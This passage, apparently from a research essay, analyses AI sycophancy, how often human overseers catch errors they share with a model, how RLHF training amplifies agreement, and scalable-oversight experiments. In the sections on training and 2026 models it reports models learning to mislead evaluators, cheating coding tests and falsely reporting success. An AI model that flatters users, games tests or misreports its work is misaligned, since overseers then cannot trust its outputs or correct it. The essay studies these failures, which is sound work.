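The sums run over every pair of scores that two annotators could give. *O* is how often each pair occurred, *E* is how often it would occur if the annotators' scores were unrelated, and *w* is the squared distance between the two scores. A disagreement between 1 and 4 therefore counts nine times as much as one between 1 and 2. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0.

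The annotators agreed with each other about sycophancy well above chance but far from perfectly, with a kappa of 0.60. An automated judge matched the human labels about as well, with a kappa of 0.63 on conversations held back for testing. Kappa measures consistency, not accuracy, and part of the disagreement may reflect different ideas of what counts as sycophancy. But the annotators had advantages that an overseer lacks, because they could read the whole conversation as outsiders and the model was not endorsing their own opinions.

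Explicit agreement is easier to label than implicit agreement. When Cheng and colleagues checked their automated labels against human ones, the labels were highly reliable at separating replies that openly endorsed a user's actions from replies that openly did not, but less reliable at separating implicit endorsement from neutrality. A reply counted as implicit endorsement if, for example, it answered the question without commenting on what the user had done. An assistant that supplies code for a more complex forest without saying that the student's diagnosis is right belongs in this harder category.

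### The missing comparison

None of these experiments compares how experts and novices respond when an AI endorses their errors. Bo and colleagues studied only novices, and the study in which an AI confirmed pathologists' flawed estimates included only experts. The other studies mostly concern political opinions and personal conflicts, where it is unclear who would count as an expert.

Bo and colleagues recruited an outside annotator with machine-learning expertise, the closest thing to an expert in the debugging study, to check GPT-4o's comparisons. On a sample of the misconceived questions, the annotator judged the correcting chatbot more accurate 83% of the time and the agreeing one 7% of the time, without knowing which was which. The students, by contrast, rated the two about equally reliable. But the annotator saw both replies to each question side by side and presumably held few of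 the misconceptions. The result suggests that someone who knows the subject can recognise an agreeable wrong answer, but it doesn't show that experts can do so when the mistake is their own.

To test whether novices are worse than experts at detecting when an AI flatters their mistakes, researchers would have to record each person's answer before the AI gave its own, then count how often each group disagreed with the AI when it endorsed a wrong answer. They would need many questions to collect enough mistakes from the experts. Some people in each group would also have to answer without seeing the AI's opinion, to show how often they would have doubted their wrong answers anyway.

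## An estimate of how often non-experts would catch a shared error

The experiments with agreeing chatbots did not count how many shared errors people rejected, so any figure for the catch rate has to come from calculation. One starting point is the grading study by Kruger and Dunning, in which students' grades correlated with their classmates' true scores at .37 in the bottom quarter and .66 in the top quarter. If grades and scores follow a bivariate normal distribution (both bell-shaped, with a straight-line relation between them), a correlation of *r* means that a grader will put two randomly chosen tests in the right order with probability

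1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

This comes to 62% for the weak graders and 73% for the strong ones, where guessing would give 50%.

These figures overstate how often graders would catch shared errors, because nobody chose the tests to match the grader's own mistakes. Suppose a grader marks tests against their own answers, which are right on 15 of 20 two-option questions, and never doubts them. If the questions are equally hard and classmates' answers to different questions are unrelated, the grades will correlate with the true scores at (15 − 5)/20 = .5. The grader will rank two tests correctly about 67% of the time, better than the students in the bottom quarter did, but will catch none of the errors they share with a classmate.

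### From confidence to a catch rate

To catch a shared error without outside help, overseers have to doubt their own answer, so the relevant measure is resolution. Researchers usually report it as an area under the ROC curve, which converts to d′, for bell curves of equal width, by the formula

d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(area),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the number of standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve. An area of 0.76 gives a d′ of about 1, and an area of 0.60 gives 0.36.

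Published areas can come close to the higher of these values. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, the average was 0.75 in a group that received feedback on their own monitoring, and the averages did not differ significantly between groups. But six questions are too few to measure any one person reliably. The areas in the feedback group had a standard deviation of 0.27, and the researchers could not calculate an area for 64 of the group's 144 people.

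Published areas are seldom broken down by skill, but we can estimate the area for a given skill level because skill limits resolution. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) notes an exception when more information arrives after the person has answered. In the puzzle experiment reported in *Skill and self-knowledge*, people's confidence ratings drew on about as much information as their answers did. Under the usual bell-curve model, someone who uses all that information and is right on 62% of equally hard two-option questions will have an area of 0.60. To reach 0.76, they would have to be right on about 80%. An area of 0.60 therefore suits a novice, and 0.76 suits someone fairly competent. A test that mixes easy and hard questions gives higher areas, since people can tell which questions are hard.

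A study of factual knowledge supports a low figure for novices. In *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026) gave 537 people in Britain 30 true-or-false statements about viruses and probability, such as "antibiotics can kill viruses". The highest scorers were clearly more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The lowest scorers were about equally unsure of their right and wrong answers, which would put their area not far above 0.5.

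Skill does not always help people recognise their own errors. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians* describes exercises on vaccine efficacy and *p* values in which people who got fewer than four of 12 answers right were better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones than those who did relatively well. The better performers were very confident in all their answers, including the wrong ones.

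The table below starts with a neutral threshold, midway between the two peaks, then lowers it to represent the effect of an AI's agreement. Each cell gives the share of wrong answers rejected (the catch rate), followed by the share of right answers rejected.

| Area | d′ | Neutral threshold | Half a standard deviation lower | One standard deviation lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 57% / 43% | 37% / 25% | 21% / 12% |
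| 0.70 | 0.74 | 64% / 36% | 45% / 19% | 26% / 9% |
| 0.76 | 1.00 | 69% / 31% | 50% / 16% | 31% / 7% |

Resolution is the same along each row, so the whole fall in the catch rate comes from the threshold. At a neutral threshold, the better overseer catches 12 percentage points more of the wrong answers than the worse one, but shifting the threshold by one standard deviation lowers each one's catch rate by more than 35 points.

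The shift is easy to miss in a test of overall accuracy. Suppose 60% of the answers are right. The overseer with a d′ of 1 judges 69% of answers correctly at the neutral threshold and 68% after a shift of one standard deviation. After the shift, they let through more than twice as many errors but reject fewer right answers, and the two changes almost cancel.

### How far agreement moves the threshold

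One standard deviation is an assumption, but theory gives an idea of how large the shift should be. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, sets out the standard rule. An overseer should reject an answer when their evidence is at least β times as likely to arise from a wrong answer as from a right one, where

β = (P(right) / P(wrong)) × (cost of rejecting a right answer / cost of accepting a wrong one).

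Each cost includes the benefit the overseer would have gained by deciding correctly. If agreement multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *k*, β is also multiplied by *k*, and the threshold moves down by ln(*k*)/d′ standard deviations.

If an AI echoes its user in 30% of cases and is otherwise right 90% of the time, *k* is about 2.5. When the AI agrees with an overseer whose d′ is 1, the overseer should lower their threshold by 0.9 standard deviations, which is close to the last column of the table. An overseer who believes the AI is independent would use a *k* of nine and lower the threshold by 2.2 standard deviations, which leaves a catch rate of under 5%.

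The same evidence should move a poor monitor much further, because they have so little to go on that almost any outside opinion outweighs their own doubts. With a d′ of 0.36, a *k* of 2.5 implies a shift of about 2.6 standard deviations, which lowers the catch rate to below 1%. A shift of one standard deviation is therefore a cautious assumption for a novice who takes the AI's agreement seriously.

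High stakes have the opposite effect, because they give an overseer reason to reject more answers. If accepting a wrong answer is nine times as bad as rejecting a right one, an overseer who thinks the AI is independent should be as strict as they would have been with no AI and both errors equally bad. When resolution is low, catching most wrong answers means rejecting many right ones. To catch 90% of wrong answers, an overseer with a d′ of 1 must reject 61% of right ones, and an overseer with a d′ of 0.36 must reject 82%. Developers who use a model's own confidence to filter its answers face the same trade-off. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a simulation with an area of 0.71, in which cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% meant discarding 52% of the right answers.

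Evidence about how much an AI's agreement affects people is thin and mixed. In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, people changed only four of the 324 diagnoses that the AI confirmed. If a third of those diagnoses were wrong and all four changes were to wrong ones, people corrected fewer than 4% of their confirmed errors. Some may have had doubts but no better diagnosis to offer. In Bo and colleagues' debugging study, however, the agreeing chatbot did not significantly raise reported confidence, which is compatible with a small shift or none.

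There is better evidence, though from AI overseers, that a threshold can move a long way while detection stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check restaurant recommendations against a list of requirements and a set of customer reviews. They varied only whether the reviews carried a label naming the restaurant and how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its work. The models caught at least 99% of the errors on average, however detailed the claims were. But as the claims grew more detailed, the share of correct recommendations that one model rejected rose from 58% to 96%, a threshold shift of about 1.5 standard deviations.

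This shift was towards rejection, the opposite of what Premise 3 predicts for agreement, and two of the five models barely moved. The experiment therefore shows how large a shift can be when only the presentation changes, but not which way people would move when an AI agrees with them.

### How well people judge an AI's answers

Experiments in which people assess AI output offer a check on these figures. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people answers from three language models, each with the model's explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. The material included exam questions from many fields, and most participants lacked expertise in them. Participants' ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than guessing, with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.59,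 0.60 and 0.59 for the three models, where 0.5 is chance. The models' internal confidence, which participants couldn't see, did much better, with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78.

On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answer after seeing the model's. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, the model had been right in 39% of cases and they were right in only 33%. The models were right on about half of these questions, so people must have rejected roughly 22% of the wrong answers and 14% of the right ones. These rates are very close to the 21% and 12% in the table for an area of 0.60 and a threshold one standard deviation below neutral.

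The match is encouraging but partly luck. These people had not stated an opinion before they saw the model's answer, so their low threshold reflects deference to the model more than the effect of being agreed with. They also had to choose a different answer to reject the model's, and people might object more often if they only had to mark an answer as doubtful. The models are old, and the researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the errors may not resemble those of a current system.

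In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues found that people were more confident in answers with long explanations than in answers with short ones, and least confident when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". Long explanations didn't improve people's judgement. The area was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. An assistant that justifies a shared error at length could therefore lower the overseer's threshold more than its agreement alone would.

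*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) allows a comparison with cases where the AI disagrees with the person. It pooled ten datasets in which people made two-way judgements, such as whether a skin lesion was cancerous or a video was fake, with and without AI advice. When the AI contradicted them, people gave up wrong judgements 34% of the time and right ones 20% of the time. Treated as a single overseer, they had a d′ of about 0.43, equivalent to an area under the ROC curve of 0.62.

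People thus abandoned only about a third of their wrong answers even when an AI told them they were wrong. They would presumably abandon fewer if it agreed with them. Berger and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that people never change their mind when the AI agrees with them, which would make the catch rate for shared errors zero. Their results also give little reason to expect skilled people to do much better, because high and low performers did not differ systematically in how well they told good advice from bad or in how readily they took it.

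In the same data, where the AI was not flattering people, it was wrong in 23% of cases. The person's own judgement was right in 13% of cases where the AI was wrong, measured as a share of all cases, and in the remaining 10% or so both made the same mistake. People resisted 80% of the wrong advice that contradicted them, so if they never doubted a shared error, they caught about 45% of the AI's errors overall. If they caught a fifth of the shared errors, this would rise only to about 54%.

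### A range, and what could move it

Non-experts who judge short answers from their own knowledge would plausibly catch about 10% to 50% of shared errors.

The top of the range applies to a fairly good monitor who starts from a neutral threshold and lowers it by half a standard deviation when the AI agrees. With no effect from agreement, people would catch 57% to 69% of errors according to the table, but only if they started from a neutral threshold, which they often don't. The untrained students in the bottom quarter of Kruger and Dunning's card-puzzle test caught about a third of their own errors with no AI involved. If an AI's agreement shifted their threshold by half a standard deviation, they would catch 18%. A shift of a full standard deviation would reduce that to 8%.

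The bottom of the range also covers popular misconceptions, where people can be surer of wrong answers than of right ones. The example based on Koriat's theory had an area of 0.34, which means an overseer would catch 39% of wrong answers at a neutral threshold and 10% after a shift of one standard deviation.

Non-experts probably miss most shared errors, as the argument concludes, but this depends more on how they respond when the AI agrees with them than on how much they know. If warnings or training could stop that agreement from shifting their threshold for rejecting an answer, the better monitors among them might catch more than half of shared errors, though they would also reject about a third of the right answers.

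Most AI output is longer than an exam answer, and length could raise or lower the catch rate. If a report contained three separate shared errors and the overseer had an independent 25% chance of noticing each, they would notice at least one 58% of the time. But errors that follow from one misconception are not independent, and long texts are tiring to check. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), people evaluated language models' answers in three rounds of different tasks. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-written errors pass.

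Longer output also makes partial disagreement more likely. An assistant might accept the student's diagnosis of underfitting and then mention that the training score is far higher than the score on fresh data. The student could then notice the conflict, so the case would no longer be a pure shared error. The range doesn't cover such cases, where catch rates should be higher.

The estimate also depends on whether overseers have time to check. The AI overseers in the restaurant experiment caught nearly every error, even when the assistant falsely claimed to have verified that point, because they always had a review in front of them that exposed the error. A person who can consult a source or run code could also do much better than by introspection alone. Suppose an overseer would catch 25% of shared errors by doubt alone. If they looked up one answer in four, chosen at random, and found the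 error in 80% of those cases, they would catch about 39%. However, real overseers tend to look things up when they feel unsure, and an AI's agreement makes them feel surer.

The calculation's main weakness is that it relies heavily on data from people working without AI. The resolution figures come mostly from such tests, and the studies with AI measured how people judge its answers in general or respond when it contradicts them. The size of the threshold shift affects the estimate most and has the least evidence behind it. To measure it, researchers could ask people how confident they are before and after an AI endorses their answers, and report the change, in standard deviations, separately for right and wrong answers.

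## What training on such overseers' ratings does to a model

When the student presses thumbs-up on a wrong diagnosis, the mistake affects one program, but if the developer trains on that click, a later model may repeat the mistake to everyone who asks a similar question. Developers usually train on ratings using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate replies, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their ratings. The developer then adjusts the assistant until the reward model scores its replies highly.

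### From a rating to a habit

Suppose that raters all believe the forest is underfitting, and they compare a reply that agrees with them to one that corrects them. The correction may alert them to their mistake, so this isn't a pure shared error. But in the data Berger and colleagues pooled, people gave up only 34% of their wrong judgements when an AI contradicted them. If a third of the raters choose the correction, the agreeing reply wins two out of three comparisons.

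A reward model gives each reply a score, *r*. Under the widely used Bradley–Terry rule, the chance that people prefer reply A to reply B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

A two-to-one preference therefore gives the agreeing reply a reward about 0.69 (ln 2) higher than the correction's. The developer then trains the assistant to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour. Ideally, this multiplies the original probability of each reply by exp(β*r*) and rescales the results to add up to one, where *r* is the reply's reward and β measures how hard the developer pushes for reward. An assistant that originally agreed with the misconception 30% of the time would do so 46% of the time at a β of 1, 77% at 3 and 93% at 5. At a β of 5, it would give the correction only 7% of the time, although a third of the raters preferred it.

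Different raters can reverse the result. Suppose only 40% of them hold the misconception, and that two-thirds of those raters and 10% of the others prefer agreement. The agreeing reply then wins 33% of comparisons, and training at a β of 3 reduces agreement from 30% to 5%. On these assumptions, agreement earns the higher reward only if more than about 70% of raters hold the misconception. Above that share, collecting more opinions makes the agreeing reply more likely to win. If all the raters hold the misconception, a majority vote of five would choose the agreeing reply 79% of the time, compared with 67% for a single rater.

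Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that training increases agreement on a question exactly when exp(β*r*) is higher on average for agreeing replies than for correcting ones, where *r* is the reward and β is how strongly training optimises for it. When β is small, the result depends on which kind of reply has the higher average reward, but when β is large, a few agreeing replies with exceptionally high rewards can be enough to increase agreement. An assistant that almost never agrees with the misconception before training will change little, because there are few agreeing replies to reinforce.

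Raters may prefer an answer that agrees with a misconception because it seems kinder, even if they don't share the misconception. Raters who do share it may prefer the answer because it matches their own opinion. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this preference for one's own opinion makes the trained model more sycophantic when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as the student does.

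They also measured how often reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which a user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer, and had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Public reward models gave the correcting replies a higher average score on most questions, but gave the agreeing replies a higher one on roughly 30–40%.

### The economics of yes-men

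Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, modelled a similar problem in the workplace. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a manager needs to estimate some quantity, such as the best setting for a machine. The manager has a rough estimate, and a subordinate can produce a more accurate one by putting more effort into investigating. If nobody will ever learn the true value, the manager can reward effort only by checking how close the subordinate's report is to the manager's own estimate.

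Suppose the manager's estimate is 40 and the subordinate's is 60. A subordinate who doesn't know the manager's estimate should report 60, since that is also their best guess of it, but one who finds out should report 40. The incentive to conform comes from the need to reward effort, so this can happen even if the manager doesn't enjoy flattery. Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay to keep their workers honest.

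The assumption that nobody learns the true value also holds for AI raters when there is no answer key. The assumption that the subordinate can discover the manager's opinion carries over too, since users often state theirs in the question. Overcoming Bias points out that managers should withhold their opinion until the subordinate has reported, much as a user can ask a chatbot a neutral question. This works in the manager-subordinate model because the manager's estimate is only imprecise. But AI raters often share the same mistakes, so a reply that repeats a popular misconception can earn a high reward even if nobody has stated an opinion.

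The assumption that the subordinate deliberately tries to please carries over least well, because training can favour pleasing replies without any such intent. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) also dispute the economic conclusion. In *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, they show that an optimal contract can secure both effort and honesty. Designing such a contract normally requires knowing how reliable each person's information is, but a developer seldom knows which misconceptions the raters hold.

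### Early evidence from preference data

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) examined whether people preferred replies that agreed with the user, using data that Anthropic had collected to train helpful assistants. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, then used the features to predict which reply people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be preferred. No feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points.

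"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested preferences between agreement and correction using 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a persuasive agreeing reply to a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the agreeing reply 45% of the time. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer explained corrections, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. The workers were judging replies to somebody else's belief, so the result doesn't show how they would have rated agreement with their own.

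Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 increasingly slanted its feedback towards users' tastes and repeated their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 drafts from an older model, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured declined. Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so human ratings were probably only one cause.

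### Raters who accepted more wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes errors harder to catch. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering had three minutes to judge a model's answer about a long passage and its argument for that answer. Another ten, all students with programming experience, had ten minutes to judge a program and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which were which.

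The reward for the reading task came either from a model trained on judgements of similar answers or from one trained on general chatbot preferences. The reward for programming depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. The table shows catch rates for questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
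|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 59% | 35% |
| Reading, general reward model | 53% | 30% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

After training, human approval of the model's outputs rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but accuracy barely changed. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. Some of the trained model's wrong programs passed every test the evaluators wrote, whereas the original model's wrong programs typically failed the first.

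*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in this experiment. The reward models for the reading task were not given the passage. The model being trained was given so little of it that 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable, so it could learn to sound convincing but could hardly learn to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether the corrected model's remaining errors were harder to catch.

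The catch rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to ordinary training. They still show what can happen when a reward model can distinguish persuasive arguments from weak ones but not right answers from wrong ones. A rater who shares the model's misconception may have a similar problem, even with the whole passage to read.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawn update is the best-documented case from a commercial system. Within two days of the full release, OpenAI saw that something was wrong and changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. It then began withdrawing the update.

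The thumbs-up signal was one of several changes, including adjustments to memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

Before launch, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and measured their approval, which the update had been partly trained to win. None of its tests measured sycophancy specifically, so the only warning came from a few testers who felt uneasy about the update. The case shows that approval can push a model towards agreement, but the account doesn't include how often the model endorsed factual errors, so we can't tell from it how many shared errors result.

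### How sycophantic models are in 2026

OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, revise its training methods and standing instructions, and test for sycophancy before each release. It also said problems with a model's behaviour could now block a launch. PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian report from October 2026, says the company increasingly emphasises having ChatGPT contradict users when warranted.

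Measurements don't show a steady decline in sycophancy across the industry. In *The Granularity Gap*, Keough (2026) tested eight versions of Google's Gemini between October 2025 and January 2026, using 350 prompts designed to elicit sycophancy. The prompts included faulty logic, false claims of expertise and demands for praise. An AI judge scored each reply from 1 (neutral or appropriately critical) to 5 (enthusiastic endorsement). Without special instructions, the average rose from 1.90 for Gemini 2.0 to 2.64 for Gemini 2.5. Gemini 3.0 improved on that, but its best version only matched the best Gemini 2.0 version. Both averaged about 1.4 when results with and without instructions were combined.

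The judge was one of the Gemini 3.0 models, and Keough, three family members and one other person checked its scores. The comparison between generations is therefore more informative than the scores themselves. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, describes a Stanford study that retested known weaknesses of language models. Nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but the tendency to agree with users had grown.

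A model's sycophancy also depends heavily on its instructions. In the Gemini study, a short instruction to put truth before agreement lowered the overall average sycophancy score from 2.21 to 1.16, and did better than a longer procedure for checking claims step by step. In Naveed and Fain's tests, instructions to be objective had a similar effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

System cards, the reports laboratories publish on new models, also describe behaviour that would please a rater who didn't check the work. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites two examples from that year. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Both behaviours can earn approval for work that is wrong, though neither is sycophantic agreement.

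### Does the model need to know what the overseer believes?

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that training a model for human approval concentrates its mistakes where reviewers are least likely to catch them. Selection is enough to cause this, even if the model never studies its reviewers.

Suppose 60% of a model's replies are right, 20% contain errors that reviewers catch 80% of the time, and 20% contain errors they catch 20% of the time. Reviewers also approve 90% of the right replies. If each round of training multiplies the frequency of each kind of reply by its chance of approval, then after five rounds 84% of replies will be right and almost all the rest will contain the hard-to-spot errors. The model now makes far fewer errors, but reviewers catch only 20% of those that remain, down from 50%, even though the calculation does not include what the reviewers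 believe.

Selection made the model more accurate here because raters were most likely to approve correct replies. When raters share a misconception, they may approve the wrong reply more often than the correction, and selection then makes the model less accurate.

Shapira and colleagues tested selection without changing the assistant at all. They drew *N* replies to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. For this procedure they prove that

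change in agreement rate = *N* × Cov(*A*, *U*^(*N* − 1)).

*A* is 1 for an agreeing reply and 0 otherwise, and *U* is the share of the assistant's possible replies that score no higher than the given one. The covariance is positive when agreeing replies are over-represented near the top of the ranking. As *N* grew, agreement became more common on questions where the reward favoured it and less common where the reward favoured correction. The assistant was not being trained, so it can't have learned anything about its raters during this test.

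Training on overseers' ratings can reward a model for agreeing with opinions that users state in their questions, and for repeating misconceptions so common that it produces them unprompted. It can't easily teach the model to flatter a misconception that only one overseer holds and never mentions. A model that inferred people's unstated beliefs from their vocabulary or earlier conversations could flatter those too, even on subjects its training never covered. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general increase. The ability to represent an overseer's beliefs would therefore make flattery worse, but a model can learn to flatter without it.

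Some errors that survive selection will not be shared errors. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems to make mistakes that people miss because no person would make them. In one of their examples, an AI system doing research names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested.

### The case that developers can avoid the problem

The arguments so far apply to rewards based on lay approval, but developers have several alternatives. For mathematics and programming, they can often reward correct answers directly by running tests or checking proofs. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on true correctness, it became more accurate and its remaining errors misled people far less often. The checks must be thorough, though, because the programming model that misled their evaluators was also rewarded for passing real tests, but only two per problem.

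Where people's judgement is still needed, developers can use experts who didn't write the question. Experts hold fewer misconceptions, and in the random-forest example the reward favoured a misconception only once about 70% of raters held it. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for user feedback has misled people in practice, but doubt that the evidence shows the same for training on paid annotators' judgements.

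Developers can also have an AI judge replies against written principles, which Shapira and colleagues see as a way to avoid inheriting raters' biases. AI judges are easy to redirect with instructions. Claude 2's reward model chose less sycophantic replies when Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers before the conversations it was scoring, but it remained much worse than a perfect judge. An AI judge may also share popular misconceptions with both the raters and the model it is judging.

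Finally, developers can penalise agreement. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest deduction that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs:

λ = (1/β) × ln(*m*₁/*m*₀),

or zero if this is negative. Here *m*₁ and *m*₀ are the averages of exp(β*r*) for agreeing and correcting replies. In the random-forest example, the deduction is ln 2, which cancels the agreeing reply's lead and keeps agreement at its original 30%. They haven't tested this deduction, but they cite a 2024 experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. A larger deduction could push agreement below its original level.

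These methods are strong evidence that training does not inevitably produce sycophancy. They work best where developers know the right answer. To penalise a model for endorsing false beliefs, for example, developers must be able to identify which beliefs are false. If they penalised all agreement instead, the model would also learn to contradict users who were right. Even if sycophancy scores fell, people and models might still share just as many errors by coincidence.

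### When nobody can check the answer

The hardest cases are tasks that have no clear test of success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe. In most sciences, later work exposes earlier mistakes, but a mistaken safety assessment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone discovers the error.

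More ratings won't help if the raters make the same mistake. One alternative is to train the model on tasks that people can check and hope that what it learns carries over to tasks they can't. An assistant trained to correct known misconceptions about random forests might then correct misconceptions that no expert has yet identified. But a developer can't measure whether this has happened without knowing the right answers. Bowkis and colleagues make a similar point about training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests so that it can design better ones. If the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, the training may not teach the model to measure it reliably either.

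The other approach is to improve the judgements themselves, by giving overseers methods for evaluating work they couldn't judge alone. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing either approach on tasks that experts find easy to judge and non-experts find hard. The experts' verdicts then serve as an answer key that the non-experts don't see.

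## Whether oversight methods make up for the overseer's weakness

Bowman and colleagues (2022) ran an early test of whether non-experts can get reliable answers from an unreliable model. People who could chat with a language model answered hard questions more accurately than people alone or the model alone. Some questions tested factual knowledge, and others were about long stories that participants had only five minutes to look through. Bowman and colleagues thought participants' strategies, such as cross-examining the model, contributed to the result.

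Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions: people answered when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. In 399 conversations about those questions, people who answered correctly had sent 4.5 messages on average, and those who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. People did best when they sent none. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so this pattern doesn't prove that people were deferring, but there is no sign in it that longer questioning exposed the model's errors. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference. Deferring selectively wouldn't have worked there, because nobody had time to read the whole story.

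Selective deference, in which a person copies a model's answers only on questions they can't answer themselves, can beat both the person and the model without any oversight. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-option questions and guesses the other 60, which gives about 55 right answers. A model that is right 65% of the time on every kind of question gets 65. If the person answers the 40 they know and copies the model on the rest, they get 79 without judging any of the model's arguments. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same strategy gives 97, so the person adds only two points to the model's score, down from 14. The strategy also doesn't correct shared errors, because people who wrongly believe they know an answer will give it whatever the model says.

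### Two experiments with a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions that few participants could answer unaided. Each question had two possible answers and covered contract law, evidence law, surgery or the invented language Lojban.

In the first experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, chosen so that GPT-3.5 answered exactly three of the four correctly when asked directly. Participants made their own guess, then questioned the model for as long as they liked, taking about seven minutes per question. Their first guesses were right 55% of the time. After talking to the model, they were right 71% of the time, reliably below the 75% they would have scored by copying its direct answers.

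Half of the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both answers before they questioned it. Those who didn't read the arguments scored 69%, reliably below 75%. Those who did scored 73%, which is not reliably different from 75%. An exploratory analysis found that they did better than the other group on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong. But they moved less towards the model's answer in general, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that this caution was greater when the model was wrong. Their stated probabilities were also further from the truth on average. Reading both sides may therefore have made them less willing to accept the model's answers more than it improved their judgement.

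The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in Britain, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, participants estimated how likely each possible answer was to be correct, read an answer from GPT-4, and revised their estimates. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave final estimates. They knew that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". One group also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

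GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. Participants with the research questions were right on 73% and those without them on 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After about 16 hours of research each, participants did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer. They must have abandoned about as many right answers as they caught wrong ones.

Research raised people's confidence in the AI's right answers and, by a smaller amount, in its wrong ones. Many participants took a failure to find contradictory evidence as support. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer." This is reasonable to some extent. If research turned up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, finding none should raise a person's confidence from 75% to 79%, and this would happen with 70% of the wrong answers. But confidence in wrong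 answers should still fall on average, because the contradictions people do find should lower it by more. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias. Another possible cause is that the available sources were confusing on the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong.

The research questions may have failed partly because they were mediocre. Experts thought only 39% of the questions written for GPT-4's wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

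GPT-4 wrote its answers in advance, without information about what participants believed, so it endorsed their mistakes only by coincidence. The experiment therefore tests deference and confirmation bias but not flattery. (In the first experiment, people could tell the model what they thought, so flattery may have influenced some conversations.) The main results also combine errors that participants already shared with errors that the AI introduced.

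### What a debate does to a shared error

When an overseer and an AI make the same mistake, the overseer sees no disagreement that would prompt them to check the answer. Debate introduces disagreement by requiring one of two AI instances to argue for a different answer.

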